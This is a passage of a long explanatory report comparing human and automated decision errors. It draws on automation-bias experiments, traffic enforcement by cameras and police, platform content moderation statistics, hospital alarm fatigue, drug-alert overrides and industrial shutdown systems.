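| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid reduced the number of errors but concentrated those that remained on the cases where it had failed, so the students' errors had a strong positive correlation with the machine's. On average, the students believed that the aid announced only 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so too much trust alone does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

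By the same averages, the aid raised success by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on events where it failed. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. People might check a less reliable aid more often, which would change that threshold.

### A second person and a warning

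Adding a second person did not reduce missed events in Skitka's second experiment, which compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone, on similar flights with the same kind of aid. The crews overlooked an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, about 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss only about 10 per cent.

In each pair, though, the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment is therefore closer to the common arrangement in which two busy people share responsibility for a screen. It provides little evidence about two people who each examine the same case separately and record their own verdict.

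Telling students that they must verify the aid's recommendations made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce. This is understandable, because a missing announcement gives a person no cue to check, unlike a wrong instruction.

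The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the earlier finding if "prevent" means "eliminate", since students who had learned about the errors still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

### Alarms that are often false

False alarms cause alarm fatigue, the opposite problem to complacency. Researchers use "reliance" for a person's willingness to do nothing while an alarm is silent, and "compliance" for their willingness to act when it sounds.

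Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied compliance with alarms in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. About 90 per cent of their participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The other 10 per cent responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real works badly unless people can tell which ones are real. Suppose three alarms in four are real. A person who responds to every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time and deals with every danger the alarm detects. A person who responds to three in four at random is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and ignores a quarter of those dangers.

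With rare dangers the loss could be much greater. In the earlier example of software screening a hospital's emails, only 1.9 per cent of 5,090 alarms were real. A reviewer who opened that same share of the alarms at random would open about 95 and find about two of the 95 leaks the software had caught. Even software that flagged every leak would achieve little with such a reviewer. Real reviewers usually have some clue about which alarms deserve attention, so few would do this badly.

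An alarm's misses mainly affect reliance. When people discover that an alarm has stayed silent during a fault, they go back to checking the gauges themselves, which takes time but restores some protection. False alarms may do more damage overall. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, an aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than one prone to misses. The false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while the misses seemed to reduce only reliance. A manager who lowers an alarm's threshold to catch more faults may lose some of those extra detections because people stop responding.

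If an aid is too inaccurate, people would do better without it. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments in 2007 and put this threshold at a reliability of about 70 per cent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts it at around 75 per cent and adds that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it. Both figures are somewhat lower than the 80 per cent that Skitka's averages imply, as we would expect if people check a less reliable aid more often.

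None of these figures can serve as a general standard for buying an alarm, because they measure reliability only as overall accuracy. A smoke alarm with a dead battery would meet such a standard, because fires are rare and it is correct whenever there is no fire.

### From students to professionals

Student experiments are good at isolating causes. Skitka could compare the same six events with and without an aid, which no airline could arrange in flight. The main effects also seem to run in the same direction for experienced people. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency and automation bias occur in both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

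Automation bias can be strong in professionals who work with AI. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Because many of the radiologists saw the same wrong suggestions, their errors would also have fallen on the same images. Similar evidence on people who supervise AI agents is only starting to appear, as in a 2026 test with 1,053 testers.

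The size of the effects is much harder to generalize beyond the laboratory. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, so the students had many chances to learn that it was unreliable. An operator may work beside a shutdown system for years without seeing it fail, and could become more complacent than the students did. An hour-long experiment also cannot test Bainbridge's claim that operators gradually lose their skills.

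Other differences favour professionals. A radiologist has stronger reasons to avoid misses than a student whose missed fault is simulated and harms nobody. Motivation also matters in the laboratory, as the title *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* indicates. Professionals may also have procedures, such as a second independent reading, that most experiments leave out.

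Most laboratory studies of rare targets include a target in 2 to 5 per cent of images, whereas North American breast screening finds cancer in 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of women. Caruso and colleagues found that thresholds shifted further as the difference in prevalence grew, so these laboratory studies may understate the problem. The natural rate is hard to study because a radiologist would have to read nearly 30,000 women's mammograms to encounter 100 cancers.

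## People and machines enforcing the same rules on roads and online platforms

Unlike in an experiment, nobody knows which events on a public road or an online platform were real violations. Researchers therefore compare the people an enforcer punishes with everyone it could have punished, or count the decisions a platform later reverses. These methods can't give a complete error profile, but they draw on millions of real cases in which people and machines enforce much the same rules.

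### Chicago's cameras and its police

A speeding driver in Chicago may be ticketed by a camera or stopped by a police officer. *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared the racial makeup of the drivers caught in each way with that of everyone using the same roads. Earlier studies had often compared them with the residents of the surrounding area, which is misleading where much of the traffic is passing through.

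No record gives the race of everyone on a road, so the researchers estimated it from mobile-phone location data on about 46 million trips in the Chicago region and the racial make-up of each traveller's census area. According to Dean (2024), in *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police*, the trips came from the company Replica, which uses phone signals to model a "synthetic" population of drivers for a typical day in 2020, before the pandemic. The enforcement records, from 2019, covered nearly 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 camera tickets. Police reports list the driver's race, but camera tickets do not. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that the researchers inferred it from the census tract to which the city had mailed each ticket.

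On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54 per cent of camera tickets and about 70 per cent of police stops. On roads where half the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for fewer than 20 per cent of police stops.

The cameras matched road use much better than the police did, but they were not wholly neutral. Levinson (2024), one of the researchers, writes in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* that cameras "don't have racial bias", although the paper itself reports that Black drivers were more likely to be subject to both kinds of enforcement. His co-author Nebiyou Tilahun told UIC Today that the reason for the small excess of Black drivers among those ticketed by cameras is unclear, but might be something the study did not examine, such as drivers' ages. The researchers knew who used each road but not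 who was speeding on it, so even a perfectly accurate camera could have produced the 54 per cent figure.

The method may also understate racial disparities in camera ticketing. Suppose two neighbours, one Black and one white, live in a tract that is half Black, and only the Black neighbour gets tickets. The method counts each ticket, and each trip by either neighbour, as half a Black driver's, so the gap between them disappears. The police figures avoid this problem because officers record each driver's race, though not always consistently. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* examines drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas whom officers recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another.

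Officers and cameras don't enforce exactly the same rules. A speed camera only measures speed, while officers also stop drivers for other moving violations. According to Levinson, more than half of all police stops in Chicago in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment. These differences could explain some of the gap. Police patrolling mainly Black areas is less likely to explain it, because the researchers compared the drivers who were stopped with the drivers on the same roads.

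### Leniency in Florida

Police officers can deliberately and partly fail to enforce a speed limit by catching a speeding driver but understating the speed on the ticket. Florida Highway Patrol officers often do this. In Florida, the fine rises by about $75 once the recorded speed reaches 10 mph over the limit. According to EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), more than 30 per cent of the drivers these officers ticket are recorded at exactly 9 mph over, and fewer than 1 per cent at 8 or 10.

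Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, used these discounts to measure bias. White drivers got the 9 mph ticket more often than minority drivers (34 per cent of their tickets, against 25 per cent). Minority drivers might have been going faster, but discounted tickets don't record the true speed. The researchers therefore estimated how fast stopped drivers really go from the tickets of the third of officers who almost never give discounts. By this measure, EconoFact reports, Black and Hispanic drivers were only about 1 mph faster, too little to explain the gap.

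Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated. In the 2018 version of their paper, *A Few Bad Apples?*, the most common type of officer showed no bias, while an officer at the 90th percentile was nearly twice as likely to give a discount to a white driver as to a minority driver.

These human errors vary between officers, so the size of a fine depends partly on who is on duty. But the errors are not independent, because they tend to fall on the same group of drivers. Adding more officers with the same bias would not average it away.

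Dismissing the most biased 5 per cent of officers would barely reduce the gap in discounts. Reassigning officers between counties would almost close it, because the least lenient officers disproportionately work where there are many minority drivers. Much of the gap therefore comes from where managers post officers, and would remain even if every officer treated all drivers alike.

A finding about one police force is a poor guide to human enforcement in general, because patterns differ from place to place. Minority officers in Florida discriminated less than their colleagues on average, but *Speed Discounting and Racial Disparities*, a study of Boston, found that minority officers there were harsher on all drivers and harsher still on minority drivers. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* adjusted speeding stops in ten US cities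 for how people actually drove there. After this adjustment, Mesa had more stops in areas with larger non-white populations, while Houston had more in areas with larger white populations.

More fundamentally, police records leave out every speeding driver whom officers chose not to stop. Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, avoided this problem by using data from the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app records each driver's location every ten seconds, whether or not an officer is watching. They matched 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to state records of speeding tickets. Compared with white drivers travelling at the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a ticket and paid 23 to 34 per cent more in fines.

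Beckwith, in *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*, adds that the comparison accounted for location and type of vehicle, and that minority drivers did not have significantly more accidents or repeat offences. The researchers used software to predict each driver's race from profile photographs, names and home locations. Random mistakes by the software would probably make the racial gap look smaller than it was. A summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute suggests that speed cameras could reduce such selective enforcement, but cautions that the findings may not apply beyond Lyft drivers or Florida.

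### What mercy costs

Leniency might be worth having if officers gave it to the right people. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, tested this on nearly 1.7 million speeding tickets from Florida. They compared drivers stopped by strict and lenient officers in the same area and on the same kind of shift. A $125 higher fine reduced the share of drivers ticketed for another traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points and slightly reduced crashes. If officers had no discretion and every driver paid the full fine, the reoffending rate would fall by about 2.2 per cent.

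About half of this loss of safety arises because discounts lower the average fine. The other half arises because officers give the discounts to the drivers whom a full fine would have influenced most. Officers tend to give full fines to the drivers most likely to offend again, whose behaviour a large fine changes least.

An officer may think it fair that the worst drivers pay the most, and Goncalves and Mello accept that this could be a legitimate aim of law enforcement. Whether a discount is an error therefore depends on what the fine is for. Someone has to decide that before a machine starts issuing fines, while officers can each use their own judgment.

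The records also contain little information about the cases where context matters most. An officer who stops a man driving his injured child to hospital can let him go at once, but if a camera catches him, he has to explain himself after the ticket arrives. The camera does allow a margin above the speed limit, but the margin is the same for every driver.

### Where cameras stand and what their tickets cost

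A speed camera applies the same threshold to every car that passes, but people choose where to put it and therefore which drivers it checks. The American news organisation ProPublica compared two Chicago speed cameras on roads with 30 mph limits. In 2020, the camera on West 127th Street, in a mostly Black neighbourhood, issued 22,389 tickets to drivers going at least 11 mph over the limit. The one on West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer neighbourhood, issued five. West 127th Street has four lanes and runs past a steel plant, with a pavement on only one side. West Montrose Avenue has two lanes, bright crossings and a concrete island that forces drivers to slow down.

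Chicago has spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, but households in mostly Black postcodes received more than twice as many camera tickets between 2015 and 2019 as households in mostly white ones. Xu and colleagues compared tickets with drivers on each road separately, so they could not have detected this kind of disparity. Even if every camera in a city treats passing drivers alike, the network as a whole can ticket some groups of residents much more often than others.

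These tickets are not false alarms if the drivers were speeding, and the cameras do prevent crashes. *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022) estimates that 101 speed cameras in Chicago reduced fatal and severe-injury crashes by 15 per cent. This reduction matters particularly to Black residents, who die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, according to a city report that ProPublica cites.

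But safety improved at only about 70 per cent of the sites, and the number of tickets a camera issued had little relationship to how much it improved safety. The number of breaches a camera catches is therefore a poor measure of the harm it prevents. The city could move the cameras that have not helped, or redesign the roads where nearly everyone speeds.

Flat fines add another inequality. A $100 ticket in Chicago can grow to $244 with late penalties. Sutton and Tilahun found that low-income residents incurred extra fees on 46 per cent of their tickets, compared with 17 per cent for upper-income residents. Mello found in *Speed Trap or Poverty Trap?* that a $175 traffic ticket caused poor drivers in Florida about as much financial distress as losing $950 of income. Even when a camera measures speeds correctly, the same ticket is a much heavier punishment for a poor driver than for a rich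 one.

In Finland, by contrast, a speeding fine depends on the driver's income once the speed is more than 20 km/h over the limit (Kaila, 2026, *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*). Drivers do not cluster just below that point to avoid the larger fine, so they may not know about it or may not control their speed that closely. Those who receive a larger fine reoffend less, but the effect soon fades. Cameras could enforce either flat or income-based fines, since lawmakers choose between them.

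Central control also makes automated enforcement easy to change. Every camera can adopt a new threshold at once, whereas a police chief would have to persuade hundreds of officers to change their habits. In 2021, Chicago lowered the threshold for camera tickets from 11 mph over the limit to 6. One driver interviewed by ProPublica received eight speeding tickets that year, five of them for going 6 or 7 mph over. The same uniformity means that one mistake can affect many drivers, as a camera fault on English motorways did.

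### YouTube's quarter with fewer reviewers

YouTube is a rare case of a company suddenly replacing much of its human checking with software. Normally, its software flagged videos that might break the rules and people reviewed them. *YouTube's Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19 (2020)* explains that reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, so these false alarms did no damage.

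The pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers in the spring of 2020. YouTube let its software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check and leave more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video, gives the number of removals before and after the change. Its article *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the numbers of appeals and reinstatements. The percentages below follow from those figures.

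| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

People appealed about the same share of removals, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. If the first quarter's appeals and reinstatements were at normal levels, the change led to 159,000 extra appeals, about three-quarters of which succeeded. This is strong evidence that false alarms increased.

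It is much weaker evidence of how many removals were wrong. By YouTube's own later judgement, at least 161,000 of the 11.4 million were. If the removals nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.6 million. The true number is probably between the two, because people whose videos broke no rule have more reason to appeal, but many won't bother.

YouTube also set its software to take down more of the doubtful videos when it removed the human check, so the figures can't show how the software would have compared with people if both had used the same threshold. Uploads may have changed during lockdown as well, and YouTube had assigned extra staff to appeals.

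The policy was meant to reduce misses and may well have done so, but appeals by people whose videos were removed cannot measure that. The software did act quickly. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42 per cent of the removed videos had never been viewed.

YouTube also reduced the harm that mistaken removals did to uploaders. Normally, a removal could count as a "strike" against the uploader. During this period, YouTube gave no strikes for removals that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. By September it was bringing human reviewers back, and its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said the machines had not been as precise as people.

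### Accuracy figures in 2026

Platforms now claim that software can be more accurate than people. The most direct comparison is still Meta's early test on adult sexual solicitation, in which its AI systems did better, but Meta did not report the number of posts. Meta also reports that another system stops 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. This suggests that software can find cases that people overlook, which is why using both is valuable. Measuring that value would also require the number of scams that people catch and the software misses.

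Meta compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than existing methods. Meta does not explain who decides the correct answers. If the experienced reviewers do, the test can't reveal mistakes they share with the system.

Software is taking over moderation work from people. Meta is moving to AI-first enforcement, and TikTok has already cut its human moderators for the EU from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). In those six months, software made 94.1 per cent of TikTok's removals without human review.

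*Meta's Integrity Reports, H1 2026 (2026)* states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This is a share of all content, nearly all of which broke no rule and was never at risk of removal, so the rate can be low even when many removals are wrong. People produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

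TikTok's figures show how much an error rate depends on whether errors are counted as a share of removals or of uploads. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in three months, about 0.5 per cent of uploads, and later reinstated 8.4 million. The reinstated videos were 4.8 per cent of removals but only about 0.02 per cent of uploads. A platform could therefore comfortably meet Meta's standard even if one in twenty of its removals was wrong.

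A quarterly average can also hide a batch of errors. Meta reports that its rate of mistakes stayed steady in the last three months of 2025, except during "a very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta does not say how long that period lasted or how many people were affected. If false positives doubled for three of the 92 days, the quarterly total would rise by only about 3 per cent, even though people posting on those days faced twice the usual risk of having a post wrongly removed.

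According to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8 per cent of them by software without human review. Later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of the automated decisions. This is the software's precision, the share of its removals that were correct. That precision still implies about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

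Precision does not measure misses, because it is calculated only from the posts that the software removed. TikTok's software made about 102.5 million correct removals. If it missed another 10 million violating posts, its miss rate was about 9 per cent. If it missed 100 million, the rate was about 49 per cent. Its precision would be 97.6 per cent in both cases.

Precision can rise while enforcement gets worse. Software that removed only the most blatant violations would almost never remove something by mistake, but it would leave all other violations online. A flood of obvious spam would also raise precision without any improvement in the software, because it would add millions of easy, correct removals.

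To estimate how much violating content it misses, a platform has to have someone label a sample of content that includes posts nobody flagged. Meta does this to estimate "prevalence", or how common violating content still is. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from about 0.2 to 0.15 per cent at the end of 2025, after Meta adjusted its detection software.

Such estimates are only as reliable as the labels. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half over the same period, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta attributes this to changes in how it trained and organised its reviewers, which altered how they labelled the samples, so the actual prevalence may not have changed.

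Meta will also use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. AI could label far larger samples than people can. But if the measuring system misses the same violating posts as the enforcing system, the estimate of misses will be too low. To detect this, people would need to keep labelling part of the sample separately.

### Local judgement and unreliable records

Moderators, like traffic officers, sometimes adapt a rule to the circumstances. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million decisions that eight large platforms reported to the EU's database over four months from September 2023. Software made the vast majority of these decisions, and platforms applied 99 per cent of them the same way across the EU. Human decisions took longer and more often applied only in particular countries.

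This doesn't prove that people understand local context better, since platforms may send them the cases that depend on national law. But when a platform applies the same decision to every case, it repeats any error in that decision, as happened when Meta wrongly added a cartoon to its bank of banned images.

The EU database and the platforms' own reports should make it possible to compare automated and human decisions, but the data are poor. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports to follow the EU's common format against 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days and took a median of 31 days to report a decision. YouTube reported 47 million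 monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Even the division between human and automated decisions is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their reports but did not label their decisions as fully automated in the database. Anyone who used those labels to compare people with machines could have put millions of decisions in the wrong group.

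### What appeals reveal about misses

Appeals to outside bodies offer some evidence on harmful posts that platforms leave online. The Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with platforms to certified independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed cases in which platforms had refused to remove posts reported as hate speech. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that the Centre overturned 70 per cent of these refusals between April 2025 and March 2026. The rate was 83 per cent for TikTok, 74 per cent for Instagram, 61 per cent for Facebook and 58 per cent for YouTube.

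These reversals are evidence of misses, but 70 per cent is not a miss rate, because people choose which decisions to appeal and are most likely to pursue the ones that seem plainly wrong. Suppose a platform refuses to remove 10,000 reported posts, and 500 of those refusals are mistakes. If users appeal 70 of the mistakes and 30 of the correct refusals, the appeals body will overturn 70 per cent of the cases it sees, even though only 5 per cent of the platform's refusals were wrong.

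Differences in reversal rates between platforms are hard to interpret for the same reason. If one platform's users appeal only the worst decisions while another's appeal almost everything, a larger share of appeals will succeed on the first platform even if both make equally many mistakes. A difficult appeals procedure would also affect the rate, because it would discourage many people and leave mainly the most determined. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta's system for challenging decisions does not meet the law's requirements.

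Platforms also reversed almost 50 million of their own content moderation decisions in two years, or about 68,000 a day, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This count of admitted errors leaves out errors that nobody contested and challenges that platforms wrongly rejected.

The Appeals Centre's figures don't separate decisions made by people from those made by software, so they can't show which of the two leaves more hate speech online. Outsiders can't find out from the EU database either, because its records describe how a platform made each decision but contain nothing that would let a researcher link it to a particular post.

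## Operating records from hospitals and industrial plants

Hospital monitors can store each alarm with the heart trace that triggered it, so an expert can later judge whether the alarm was correct. In industrial plants, technicians test shutdown valves on a schedule and record which ones fail. Both kinds of record cover people and machines that work alongside each other for years. A platform's log, by contrast, shows what the platform decided but rarely includes enough information to tell whether the decision was right.

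### An alarm every eight minutes

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital throughout March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

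Four nurses with PhDs reviewed 12,671 alarms for six disturbances of heart rhythm, using all seven available heart traces and, where necessary, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8 per cent of the alarms false. The false share was 32 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and 97 per cent for one kind of slow heartbeat. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm.

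Many true alarms needed no response either. The nurses confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Counting false alarms, staff received about 300 alarms for this rhythm for every one that called for treatment. The 12 longer episodes occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

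The false alarms were far from random. One patient accounted for 45 per cent of all the alarms the nurses judged, because the heart signal was weak in most of the traces and the software undercounted the beats. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too. Another patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days, and no nurse raised the limit. Nurses had also switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients who had pacemakers. Some of the false alarms were therefore partly caused by human error, and correcting a few settings would have removed thousands of them.

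Other hospitals have similar problems. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alarms per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. It also describes a children's unit where staff classified 2,176 alarms in a week and found that only 5.5 per cent led to a change in treatment.

Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died at a well-known American hospital in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. The monitor had detected the danger, but its earlier false alarms had helped cause the staff to miss it, as one would expect from the laboratory work on unreliable alarms. How often this happens is unknown, because the San Francisco study counted alarms but not nurses' responses to them.

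### What an override means

Prescribing software also records the response to each warning, because a doctor has to accept or override it. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Rates have stayed high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, and it cites other recent studies that found rates of 91 to 96 per cent.

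Some overrides are correct, as when the software warns about two drugs that a patient has safely taken together for years, with regular blood tests. To find the mistaken ones, someone has to check each override against the patient's record. Karen Nanji and colleagues reviewed overrides this way for American outpatient clinics in 2014 and judged about half of them appropriate. The share was above 90 per cent for allergy warnings but about 12 per cent for warnings about patients' kidney function.

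The override rate alone can therefore mislead. Suppose doctors at one hospital override 95 of every 100 alerts, and 95 per cent of those overrides are appropriate. They wrongly dismiss about five alerts. Doctors at a second hospital override only 60 of every 100, but half of those overrides are inappropriate, so they wrongly dismiss 30, about six times as many as at the first hospital.

### Repetition or overwork

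Hospitals need more staff if doctors dismiss alerts because they are overworked, but better software if the alerts themselves are the cause. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested such explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

These clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of their 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, a rate too low to fall much further. The results are clearer for the 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of those they received. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year accepted about the same share as those who saw fewer. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder a clinician received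 per visit, and 10 per cent lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to an alert. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. In an earlier study they cite, however, the response rate to alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Whether responses decline may therefore depend on what the alert is for.

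The finding on workload is weaker than it looks, because a yearly total of visits cannot show whether a doctor dismisses more alerts on a busy afternoon. Repetition may lower acceptance, but low acceptance may also cause repetition, since a reminder that a doctor ignores is likely to appear again at the patient's next visit. Repeats still seem a sensible place to start cutting, because they made up about a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts.

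Timing also affects whether people act on an alert. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant described dismissing a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when the participant had opened the chart for another purpose. The prompt may still have been correct.

### Fewer alerts or firmer ones

A hospital whose doctors ignore alerts can remove some of them or make them harder to ignore, but both options have drawbacks. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies, most of them weakly designed, and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. Removing alerts at random would therefore probably do harm. Only 11 of the studies measured what happened to patients, and seven of these found a benefit.

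*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) shows how much a single useful alert can contribute. Software for treating sinus infections first logged its alert without displaying it, then interrupted doctors with it. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7 to 30 per cent, though 70 per cent still got something else. Doctors typically needed seven seconds to deal with the alert.

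Making alerts harder to override can injure patients when the alarm is false. A doctor can dismiss an ordinary false alert in seconds, but a block delays treatment until somebody finds a way round it. Bell and colleagues describe a trial in which software almost completely blocked doctors from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a certain antibiotic. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others stopped taking warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early.

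Bell and colleagues include the best evidence for having fewer alerts, a randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues in Dutch intensive care units. The units displayed alerts only for drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Doctors then prescribed fewer of these combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

Most hospitals that cut alerts rely on judgement instead. One hospital asked its doctors about 35 types of alert and removed two that it considered of little importance to safety, according to *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025). One of the two, the "Powerful Drug" alert, informed the doctor but required no immediate action. Other remedies include ranking alerts by severity and using machine learning to suppress those a doctor is likely to dismiss. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing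 patterns* (2026) notes that these remedies have proved feasible in single-site studies, but feasibility does not show that they prevent harm.

### A trip that asks nobody

An automatic trip in a plant removes the override problem by acting without a person. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the example of a large storage tank that must not overfill. When two sensors both read a high level, the logic unit closes the inlet valve.

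In a typical design, an electric current holds such a valve open against a spring. When the logic unit cuts the current, the spring shuts the valve, and the operator learns about it from the screen. A power cut also shuts the valve, which stops production and leaves the tank safe.

The number of sensors that must agree before a plant shuts down works like an alarm threshold. If two sensors must both read high, one faulty sensor can't shut down the plant unnecessarily, but one stuck at a low reading prevents a needed shutdown. If either sensor can trigger a shutdown alone, false shutdowns are more common and missed ones are rarer. Engineers choose between these risks when they design the plant, whereas a nurse or doctor has to choose again at every alarm.

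### Where the operator's one in ten comes from

Risk analysts usually assume that an operator fails one time in ten. This matches the limit in HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which treats an alarm and its operator as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A plant that claims a larger reduction must meet the standard for automatic safety systems. At the lowest integrity level, an automatic shutdown must fail less than once in every ten times it is needed, and at level 3, less than once in every 1,000.

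There is little data behind the figure that operators fail one time in ten. It matches a 1983 estimate, cited by Bridges and colleagues, that workers in a nuclear control room have a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis if they have ten minutes, and 99 per cent if they have 40. The method of Bridges and colleagues still lets a plant claim one in ten on expert judgement alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes and clear instructions, can act alone, and can see whether the action is working.

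Bridges and colleagues, who advise plants on such safeguards, prefer drills. They report 98 drills at three chemical companies, in which a supervisor handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Every operator responded correctly in time, usually within seven minutes. With no failures in 98 attempts, the true failure rate for such drills is probably below 3 per cent. But the card replaced the alarm, so the drills did not test whether an operator would notice a real alarm among others.

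Their method for estimating failure rates gives less reassuring results. An operator who practises a response once a year, in otherwise ideal conditions, would fail about 2 per cent of the time. Written procedures that are no more than 75 per cent accurate, which they describe as normal in the industry, would multiply that rate by 20, to about 44 per cent. The multipliers are partly judgement, but a plant clearly has to work to achieve a failure rate as low as one in ten.

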